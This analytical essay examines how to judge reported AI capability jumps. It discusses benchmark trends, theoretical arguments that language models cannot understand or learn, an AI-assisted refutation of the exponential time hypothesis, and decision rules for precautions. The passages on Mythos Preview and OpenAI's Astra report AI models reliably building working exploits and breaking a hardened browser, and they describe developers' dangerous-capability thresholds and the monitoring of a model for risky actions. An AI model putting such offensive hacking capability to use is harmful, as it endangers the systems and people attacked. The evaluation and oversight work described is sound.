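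The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, wrote that Mythos Preview was "tuned to particular things" and was not a giant advance towards general intelligence. That is compatible with the jump, because a model can be five months ahead on an average of many benchmarks and still be ordinary at some things. Anthropic had not claimed artificial general intelligence either. Marcus added that the model was no better at biology than the previous one. That was at least too sweeping, since its score on a test of reading figures from biology papers rose from 75% to 89%, while human experts scored 77%.

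### What happens when size is held fixed

Mythos Preview was larger than Anthropic's Opus models and cost five times as much per token at launch. Mowshowitz argues that it was above the trend line because Anthropic had learned to make good use of the extra size. Scaling laws predict some gain from a larger model, so on this view an ordinary rate of progress and a bigger model together explain the result.

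Opus 4.7 is evidence in his favor. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic conceded the model was weaker than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was only one point above the old trend line, which is less than a month's progress. Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that if a new method had raised all of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 should have risen too. But the two models came out so close together that Opus 4.7 might have been too early to benefit.

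Readers of Sempere's estimate had already argued about this in the case of GPT-3, which in 2020 had ten times as many parameters as the largest model before it. Some said that gains following a known scaling law are continuous progress, and that any jump was in OpenAI's spending. Others replied that several of the historical discontinuities also came from sudden investment. AI Impacts counted the atomic bomb as a discontinuity without subtracting the cost of the Manhattan Project.

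Holding model size fixed is right for someone who wants to know whether research methods have improved faster than before. A bank worried about hackers has no reason to hold it fixed, because the hackers may use the larger model.

### Finding bugs and exploiting them

Epoch's estimate of seven months differs from the three weeks or so in *How good is Mythos?* because the two rest on different tests and partly on different versions of the model. Some evaluators had tested an early version that was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger one in April. Several of the tests available in May were also too easy to separate the two companies' models. One of these was CyberGym, which the blog post presents as its strongest evidence against a large jump and which Epoch considers practically saturated. By June, two harder benchmarks were available, and Mythos Preview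 did much better on them than GPT-5.5, which Epoch puts at three months ahead of trend. Epoch's estimate is better for this reason, though its interval of 3 to 13 months leaves the size of the jump very uncertain.

Those benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, which means turning a known weakness in a program into a way to attack it. Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser show how abrupt the change was. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs, but it still beat the earlier models when Anthropic removed them. Opus 4.6 was roughly like an early aircraft without the range to cross the Atlantic, because it could find the bugs but rarely managed the last step of exploiting them.

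Scott Alexander, another blogger, argues that choosing such a threshold can make any steady progress look sudden. If an AI's IQ starts at 100 and rises by one point a year, its score on tasks that require an IQ of 120 will stay at 0% for twenty years and then jump to 100%. All-or-nothing scoring on sums has the same effect. He notes that scores on Cybench, an older set of hacking problems, had climbed from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. Mowshowitz accepts the point but replies that sometimes the tasks above the threshold are the ones that matter, and a half-finished exploit is no use to an attacker.

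The evidence is weaker for the other half of hacking, finding vulnerabilities. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations with access to Mythos Preview were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and nobody gave an older model the same budget. One start-up claims that even small, freely available models can recognise several of the bugs Anthropic publicised.

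Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited library that programs use to transfer data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding bugs. It may also mean that curl has few bugs left. Even a perfect bug-finder would find little in such code, so the result does little to measure the jump.

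### What later models have shown

In April, a reader could have explained Mythos Preview in two ways. Either progress had jumped once and would then continue at the old rate, or it had become permanently faster. The two explanations predict different scores for Anthropic's next leading model, Claude Mythos 5, which came out on 9 June, 63 days after Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's June calculation puts Mythos Preview at 158.9 points. Mythos 5, released 63 days later, scored 161.29. The old rate of 13.6 points a year would have given about 161.3, while the two rates from April, 28.8 and 67.4 points a year, would have given 163.9 and 170.5.

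A single upward shift predicts almost exactly this score, and Anthropic interprets it as one. However, the estimate's 95% interval of 157.3 to 165.4 rules out the fourfold acceleration but not a doubling. Anthropic calls the score inconsistent with compounding acceleration, which is a somewhat stronger claim than one model with such a wide interval can support.

Other models make the single shift more plausible. Opus 4.8, released in late May, stayed on the old trend line like Opus 4.7, and according to Anthropic (2026) it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, though it couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR also used past trends to reach its view, so this is not fully independent support for the trend.

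Opus 5 followed in July and was not more capable overall than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 on its hacking tests. Both results are compatible with steady progress from the new, higher level.

The public index, which includes all companies, shows a similar pattern over a longer period. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch had measured 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. If that rate had doubled across the industry when Mythos Preview appeared, the best score in September would have been several points higher.

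## Theories on which the capability is impossible

A trend can make a jump in ability improbable this year, but some background theories imply that a certain kind of system will never have an ability, however large it grows. A reader who is sure of such a theory can dismiss every report of the ability, just as she can dismiss a claim that a program decides every case of the halting problem. So it matters a great deal whether the theory is true and applies to the system in the report.

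### Learning meaning from text alone

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. By form they mean the observable part, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to communicate:

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intentions. These intentions are usually about something outside language. A language model's training text contains samples of E and none of I, and Bender and Koller hold that nobody can learn how two sets are related by looking at only one of them.

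Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk. When A describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it can pass as B by complimenting her. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail to pass as B here, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

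Critics have attacked both the definition and the inference. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) rejected the definition, arguing that much of a word's meaning lies in how the concept behind it relates to other concepts, and that a model could learn those relations from text. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" without ever having pointed at either.

The inference fails if text contains information about the world its writers were describing. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues tested a small version of this by training a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board. They could work out the contents of each square from the network's internal activity with an error rate of about 2%, compared with 26% for an untrained network. When they altered the internal representation of the board, the network's choice of moves changed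 to match. The experiment shows that a system can recover the unstated situation behind a text from the text alone, though Bender and Koller could reply that the network had found a pattern in the moves without learning anything about physical discs.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, adds that how much a machine can learn about the world by induction depends on what our universe is like. Anyone who says a machine can't learn about the world this way therefore needs evidence about the universe as well as a definition of meaning.

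The octopus has also read far less than a language model. It has seen only two people's messages, which may never have mentioned bears, while a model's training text includes a lot of advice about them. The octopus could therefore fail because it has read too little, rather than because it has learned only from text.

### Failing at a task and failing to understand it

Bender and Koller's argument combines a thesis about understanding with a prediction about behaviour, that a system trained only on form will fail at certain tasks. In an appendix, they gave the language model GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", got poor completions, and argued that such a problem was beyond any pure language model. That same year GPT-3, trained only on text, got 80% of three-digit additions right, so the prediction was wrong on this point.

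The thesis about understanding is that even a system that gives the right answers doesn't know what they mean. The philosopher John Searle defended a similar thesis in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but writes perfect replies in it by following a rulebook. Searle accepted that the replies were perfect but denied that the man understood them, so no test score could refute him.

For the same reason, Searle's thesis gives no reason to doubt a reported score. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds when it tries. Someone who agrees with Searle should therefore find a reported score of 70% as credible as anyone else does.

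People sometimes switch from defending the prediction to defending the thesis after a model passes a test they expected it to fail. They may do so, but they should then give up the prediction. The thesis might still support another prediction, such as that a system without understanding will fail once the questions are unfamiliar enough. If a critic names those questions in advance, a test can refute that prediction.

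### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, he says the models struggle with basic logic, can't retain information for long or plan anything complex, and give convincing answers only on topics their training data covers.

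In talks in 2023, he gave a mathematical reason: errors compound, which is also why all-or-nothing scores jump. If each token has a one in a thousand chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 10,000 tokens has about a 0.005% chance of being right.

LeCun's calculation is correct if the errors are independent, but it also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. If a model made one uncorrected error per million lines, its chance of getting all 17 million lines of Alpöge's Riemann proof right would be about one in 24 million. Lean rejects invalid steps, so a model working with it can find and fix its errors. The calculation may describe a model that writes its answer without checking it, but the systems behind recent capability claims don't usually work that way.

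He has also compared how much data models and children receive. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about 20 million bytes a second through the eyes. That is about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models of the time. He concludes that text leaves out most of what people learn about the physical world. Critics reply that bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because what a person sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next. They add that people born blind still become intelligent.

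LeCun's alternative is a "world model", which learns how its surroundings behave. The Decoder reports that V-JEPA, a system Meta trained on video, showed a much better grasp of intuitive physics than language models that can also process images, and needed far less data. This is evidence that video is a good way to learn physics, but it doesn't show that a language model could never learn it.

After the Riemann announcement, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he offered no specific evidence in his post. LeCun replied on 22 November 2026 that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (NDTV, 2026). He wrote that there were still no cars with level-5 autonomy (driving without human intervention in all conditions), though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and no robots that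 could match an untrained eight-year-old.

In that reply, LeCun disputed what Musk had inferred from the proof, not the proof itself, and he was right that proving a theorem doesn't show an ability to drive. One reader objected that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training, which is a fair criticism of the comparison but doesn't support Musk's inference.

If Alpöge's account of Claude's part in the proof is accurate, the proof counts against LeCun's claim that models give convincing answers only on topics their training data covers. It is much weaker evidence about whether language models can lead to human-level intelligence. An ability that language models lack in 2026 may still appear later, so its absence doesn't settle that question either. Testing LeCun's view also requires deciding what counts as a language model. If a future system that learns from text, video and its own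 actions succeeds, he could say it succeeded because it was no longer a language model. His theory would survive, but it would no longer be a reason to doubt reports about that system.

### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claim to have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the time needed grows impossibly fast as the problem gets bigger. They infer that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". Van Rooij and Guest have since warned psychologists against using AI models as a substitute for studying human thought (in a paper described in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*).

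The theorem concerns a problem called AI-by-Learning. An imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it. She must find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit, for which

P(*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours suitable in situation *s*, and *n* is the size of the situation's description. If two of ten possible behaviours are suitable, guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and Ingenia needs a success rate only slightly higher than that. The margin ε can shrink as *n* grows, as long as it shrinks no faster than some power of 1/*n*. She can also fail in most of her attempts to find a program.

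The argument is appealing because Ingenia's task is easier than that of real engineers, who have limited, messy data and want a system that does far better than guessing. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if she can't do her task in a reasonable time, real engineers can't do theirs.

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already knew to be intractable. Someone receives examples that each have a label of 0 or 1. She is promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and she has to say which. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, this person could run it on the examples and see whether the resulting program beat chance. She would then have a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, so Ingenia can't have such a method. ("Intractable" here rests on the belief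 that certain problems, called NP-hard, have no fast solution. Nobody has proved this, but nearly all computer scientists accept it.)

Guerzhoy objects that *D* changes meaning. When the problem is introduced, *D* is the distribution of situations and human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The proof shows that no fast method learns from *every* such distribution. Theorists had known since the 1980s that some simple functions are too hard to learn from examples. A method could still work on human behaviour even if it fails on Perfect-vs-Chance, whose examples might come from a code designed to be unbreakable.

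He shows how much the assumption matters by replacing human behaviour with another task. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would equally "prove" that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test that neural networks have done well on since 2012, or even to tell dark images from light ones.

Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language research, summarised the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers supply those assumptions. For example, a network built for images detects the same small patterns anywhere in a picture, which helps with photographs but would be useless on a secret code.

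Guerzhoy considers whether someone could repair the proof. If people can carry out any algorithm in their heads, some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as the worst distribution. But human memory is small, and people write down the intermediate steps of long calculations, which gives a learner more to work with. Leaving those steps out could make the task impossible for reasons unrelated to the learner's intelligence, just as nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key.

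He concludes that van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that human behaviour is unlearnable, and I think he is right. He doesn't claim that it is learnable. Even if their theorem were repaired, it would not make most capability claims improbable, since a model can prove theorems or fix software without behaving like a person across all human situations.

Other worst-case results can be misread in the same way. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes a 1974 theorem by Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin, which shows that even for a simple theory of the real numbers, any procedure that finds proofs takes exponentially long in the worst case. The theorem is no reason to doubt a reported proof of a particular statement, because that statement may be much easier to prove than the worst case.

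### Networks that should have overfitted

Machine learning had already been through a similar episode with theorems that nobody disputes. A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Classical learning theory limits how badly. In a standard version for questions with two possible answers, with 95% confidence,

test error ≤ training error + √((*d*(ln(2*n*/*d*) + 1) + ln 80) / *n*),

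where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* measures the model's flexibility. Roughly, *d* is the largest number of examples that the model could fit whatever their labels were.

If a model makes no mistakes on 50,000 training examples and *d*, the measure of its flexibility, is 1,000, its error on new examples will be at most about 34%. If *d* is 50,000, the limit is about 130%, which rules nothing out because error can't exceed 100%. Many people took this to mean that such flexible models *would* do badly. One standard textbook warned that a model with zero training error would typically generalise poorly.

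Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published an experiment on this in 2017. They randomly labelled 50,000 small photographs from ten categories, such as cats and trucks. The labels had no pattern to learn, yet a network with about 1.6 million parameters fitted every one. On new photographs it was right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing. When they trained the same network on the true labels, without special measures against overfitting, it again fitted them all and classified about 86% of new photographs correctly.

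The network was therefore flexible enough to memorise anything, but it still generalised well when there was something to learn. Its flexibility was the same in both runs, so flexibility can't explain the difference between 10% and 86%.

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new examples first falls and then rises, as textbook theory predicted. The error peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit all the training examples, and then it falls again, often below its earlier minimum. In one experiment, small networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from 4,000 images, with ten outputs for each image. The error peaked near 40,000 parameters, the number of images times the number of outputs, and larger networks did better.

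Fitting a curve to some points shows why this can happen. When a formula has just enough adjustable numbers to pass through every point, only one curve fits, and it may swing wildly between them. With many more adjustable numbers, many curves fit. If the training method tends to find a smooth one, the larger model makes better predictions.

None of this contradicted the theorems. The formula above gives a guarantee only when *d* is small, and the lack of a guarantee is not a prediction of failure. Other classical results do predict failure, but they show only that for any learning method there is *some* distribution on which it needs a great many examples. Photographs of cats and trucks apparently do not follow such a distribution. Van Rooij's theorem also leaves open whether the data of interest follow a hard distribution.

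### Being sure of the theorem but not of its reach

Data can't outweigh a valid theorem, but a theorem applies to a real system only if the system meets its conditions, and whether it does is an empirical question. If a reported capability conflicts with the theorem, either the report is wrong or the system doesn't meet those conditions. This is a narrower form of Duhem's problem, that a failed prediction doesn't show which of the assumptions behind it is false. Here the theorem itself is not in doubt.

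Suppose a reader is certain that a theorem is true and 95% sure that it applies to a particular model. If it applies, the model can't have the reported ability. If it doesn't, she would give the model a 10% chance of having the ability. Her prior probability that the model has the ability is therefore 5% of 10%, or 0.5%.

A company now announces that the model has the ability. If there was a 5% chance of the same announcement without the ability, her probability that the ability is real rises only to about 9%, and she can reasonably expect the announcement to be mistaken. If a thorough audit has cut that chance to 0.1%, her probability rises to 83%. Her confidence that the theorem covers this model then drops from 95% to 16%, while her confidence in the theorem itself stays at 100%.

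Her 95% deserves as much scrutiny as the report. To support it, she needs to name the theorem's conditions and say why this system meets them. Bender (2026) complains that "artificial intelligence" still has no precise definition and covers everything from predicting protein shapes to playing chess, so a proof that "AI" can't do something has to specify the kind of system it covers.

### A conjecture that people treated as a limit

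Computer scientists also rely on limits that nobody has proved. One of the most widely used was the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition mentions up to three variables, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices, but the best earlier algorithms needed only about 1.31ⁿ steps, or 2 to the power 0.39*n*. The hypothesis was that, for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2 to the power ε*n* steps.

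On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an AI-generated disproof. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the exponent of the new running time as

*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*),

which eventually falls below ε*n* for every ε above zero.

The claim now has good support. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's proof was verified in Lean with a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues, who mostly work at MIT and study this kind of problem, state outright that the hypothesis is false. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted their own 18-page elementary refutation. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were theirs, though they used ChatGPT extensively. Some writers remained cautious,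 and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still refers to preprints that "claim to refute" the hypothesis.

Most of the hundreds of papers that seemed to support the hypothesis before October only assumed it, in theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this other problem is hard too". Such theorems gave it some indirect support, because a fast algorithm for any of those other problems would have refuted it and nobody had found one. But failed searches are much weaker evidence than a proof. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated, while Paturi was surprised (The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026)).

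The theorems that assumed the hypothesis are still valid, but the hypothesis is false. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Brunner and colleagues are more optimistic. They replace the hypothesis with a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, and show that most of the results survive with slightly smaller exponents. For example, for the problem of finding a round trip through every point of a network drawn without crossings, the original hypothesis ruled out algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than √*n*, or *n* to the power 0.5. The 1990 conjecture still rules out an exponent of *n* to the power 0.49, or any other power below 0.5. They also discuss weaker conjectures to fall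 back on if this one fails too.

The refutation also doesn't give anyone a faster program. If the hidden constant in the new exponent were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the exponent for a problem with 2¹⁰⁰ variables would be about 0.66*n*, which is worse than the older 0.39*n*. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* adds that the new algorithms don't settle whether NP-hard problems have fast solutions, so they don't affect van Rooij's theorem.

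A reader who trusted the hypothesis would have been wrong to reject the proofs because of it, but could still have reasonably doubted a company that said its software could now solve every large 3-SAT problem quickly. Applying the new result takes similar care. *Monotone Local Search* considers problems whose solution has to be a connected piece of a network. The natural way to turn such a problem on *n* points into 3-SAT uses about *n* log *n* variables. With that many variables, the exponent in the new formula grows faster than *n*, so the time bound is worse than the one for trying every subset of the points.

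## Acting on a claim one does not believe

Whether to believe a claim and whether to act on it are separate questions. A reader who has checked a report and concluded that it is probably false may still have reason to act on it, just as people buy fire insurance without believing that their houses will burn down.

### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't decide what to accept without considering how much harm a mistake would do. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on what would happen if she were wrong. She should be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison, but she can accept with less confidence that a batch of belt buckles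 has no defects, because a bad buckle does little harm.

Someone might object that the scientist could just report a probability and let other people decide whether to accept the hypothesis. Rudner answered that if she reports a probability of 95%, she has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, so she has already made the same kind of judgement.

Jeffrey (1956) defended the objection in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for active virus. A doctor wants the vaccine for children and a vet wants it for pet monkeys. The same evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so if the laboratory simply accepts or rejects the claim that the vaccine is safe, it may make the wrong decision for one of them. If it instead tells them the probability that the vaccine is safe, each can decide whether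 to use it. A scientific law is a harder case, because people will use it for purposes that the scientist can't foresee.

Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. He admitted that his own view had difficulties that "may be fatal". One is that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. But he thought these difficulties did not save Rudner's view.

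Philosophers still disagree about this. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, also denies that scientists can keep values out entirely, even when they are only weighing evidence. The case for advisers seems stronger, because an adviser often has to put a risk in a category such as "high" or "not high". If she can't tell which category a system belongs in, she has to consider which mistake would be worse.

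Rudner and Jeffrey disagree about the scientist's job, but they agree that a probability alone isn't enough to decide what to do. Concluding that a claim may be set aside because it is probably false therefore also requires a premise about the consequences of being wrong.

### A precaution worth taking at 5%

Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, distinguish two kinds of burden of proof. The evidential burden falls on the person whose claim is less probable given what experts already know. The prudential burden also depends on how bad each possible error would be. A smoke alarm should be sensitive enough to give some false alarms, because missing a fire is much worse. A criminal court should require strong evidence to convict, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Someone who reports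 a dangerous AI capability may therefore bear the evidential burden, while someone who opposes acting on the report bears the prudential one.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI model has a dangerous capability. If it does and nobody acts, the loss will be 100, in whatever unit she likes. A precaution that costs 2 would prevent the loss entirely. If she does nothing, her expected loss is

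0.05 × 100 = 5.

The precaution costs 2 whether or not the capability is real, so she should take it, even though there is a 95% chance that it will turn out to have been unnecessary. In general, a precaution that fully prevents a loss is worth taking when

probability of the capability > cost of the precaution / size of the loss.

The threshold here is 2%. Someone who waits until the claim is more likely true than false uses a threshold of 50%, which would be right only if the precaution cost half as much as the loss.

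### When to test first

The reader might do even better by testing the claim before taking the precaution. Suppose a test costs 0.5, detects a real capability 90% of the time, and wrongly reports an absent one 10% of the time. She takes the precaution only if the test is positive.

| Policy | Cost if the capability is real | Cost if it isn't | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 5 |
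| Take the precaution now | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Test first | 12.3 | 0.7 | 1.28 |

The 12.3 is the sum of the price of the test, a 90% chance of paying for the precaution, and a 10% chance of missing the capability and losing 100. Testing first has the lowest expected cost and would remain the best policy at any test price up to 1.22.

A positive result raises the probability of the capability to only 32%, so the claim is still probably false, but the reader should then take the precaution. A negative result lowers the probability to 0.6%, which is below her threshold, so she can stop worrying about the capability.

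A poor test can be useless even if it is free. If this one detected the capability only 60% of the time when it was present, a negative result would leave the probability at 2.3%, and she would still need the precaution.

If she has the better test, she should run it first when her initial probability is between about 0.8% and 11%. Above 11%, she should take the precaution immediately, and below 0.8%, neither the test nor the precaution is worthwhile.

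These figures assume that the loss does not occur while she waits for the test result. If a real capability would carry more than about a 16% chance of the loss occurring during the test, it is better to take the precaution at once. She may also be able to take it temporarily and drop it if the test is negative.

### Why an alarming claim isn't enough

The threshold seems easy to abuse, because anyone who wanted attention or money would only have to describe a large enough disaster. If a loss of 100 justifies a precaution at a probability of 2%, a loss of 100,000 justifies the same precaution at 0.002%.

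A claim about the size of a possible loss needs evidence too. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving would be eternal damnation. Pigliucci and Boudry ask why anyone should accept that God, if he exists, would punish unbelievers. Similarly, someone who says an AI model could cause a catastrophe has to explain how the capability would lead to one. Pigliucci and Boudry also warn that people who ignore prior probabilities misuse the precautionary principle and can paralyse public policy.

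Money and time impose another limit. An agency with a budget of 100 might receive 500 claims a year like the one above. It could afford the precaution for 50 of them and prevent an expected loss of 250. If it tested first, it would spend an average of 0.78 per claim, so it could deal with about 128 claims and prevent an expected loss of about 577. It still couldn't examine the other 372. A low probability can be a good reason to examine a claim last, even if the agency would act on it with a larger budget.

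Taking a precaution after every frightening report may also encourage people to make more such reports, and a smaller share of all reports would then be true. Pigliucci and Boudry describe a similar problem for sceptics who feel obliged to explain every alleged UFO sighting, since believers can always produce another.

False alarms can also do harm beyond the price of the precaution. Pigliucci and Boudry's example is Senator Joseph McCarthy, who argued that someone might be a communist because nothing in the files disproved it. The people he wrongly accused bore the cost. In the example of the dangerous capability, suppose that an unnecessary precaution also does 4 units of harm to people who were using the model for legitimate work. Its expected cost rises to

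2 + 0.95 × 4 = 5.8,

which is more than the expected loss of 5 from doing nothing. At 5% the reader should then no longer take the precaution without a test. Testing first would cost 1.66 on average, even counting this harm, because the test would prevent most of the false alarms.

### How OpenAI has used precautionary thresholds

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm is rated High and requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs, had reached this level. OpenAI still treated the model as High when releasing it in July 2025.

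The evidence on ChatGPT agent was mixed. It did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, although all the models beat the average human score of 40%. It scored higher than any other model on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but lower than the median expert. Seven specialists who tried it thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced user back by months.

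OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already close to the High level and that small improvements add up. This is a good reason for caution, because a developer who compares each model only with the last one could cross any threshold without noticing. But it doesn't show how close ChatGPT agent was to the threshold.

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who wrote that the company couldn't "say for sure" that the model would enable a novice to cause such harm. He thought it would still have been deeply irresponsible to release it without safeguards, which included refusing dangerous requests and sending suspicious ones to experts for review. NTI's *Risky Business* praises the decision as a model for other developers. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security.)

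OpenAI didn't publish a probability, so outsiders can't tell whether it was acting on a claim it thought improbable. Barak called the risk "very real", which suggests a figure well above 5%. Following Jeffrey's advice to report the probability would have helped, because a hospital or government might weigh the consequences differently from OpenAI.

In cybersecurity, a model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level for its forthcoming model Astra. Its grounds were preliminary tests that showed a large improvement and an assessment of the model by experts. These grounds are stronger than the phrase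 requires, since "cannot rule out", taken literally, applies to any capability with a probability above zero.

As testing continued, OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and monitored the model for risky actions. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke through a hardened browser's defences and ran commands on the computer.

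In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later with stronger protections. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development as a precaution, and it warned users that the new safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

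The September tests support what OpenAI had suspected in August, though outsiders have to trust the company's account of them. The August precautions would have been justified even without this result. Someone who rightly takes precautions against a series of 5% risks will find that about 19 out of 20 of those precautions turn out to be unnecessary.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of help that had worried OpenAI. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic,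 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial's result is evidence against a large effect on ordinary novices. It also weakens the argument based on written tests, where the models had done well compared with experts. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with language models and 12% without, so they overestimated how much the models would help.

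But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues estimate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose a reader gives a 5% probability to the claim that the models triple a novice's odds, and otherwise expects no effect. If there were no effect, the trial would find no significant difference about 95% of the time, so finding none lowers her probability to about 1.5%. If the claim is instead that the models double the odds, her probability falls to about 3.4%. If she takes a precaution only when her probability is above 2%, she would drop it in the first case and keep it in the second.

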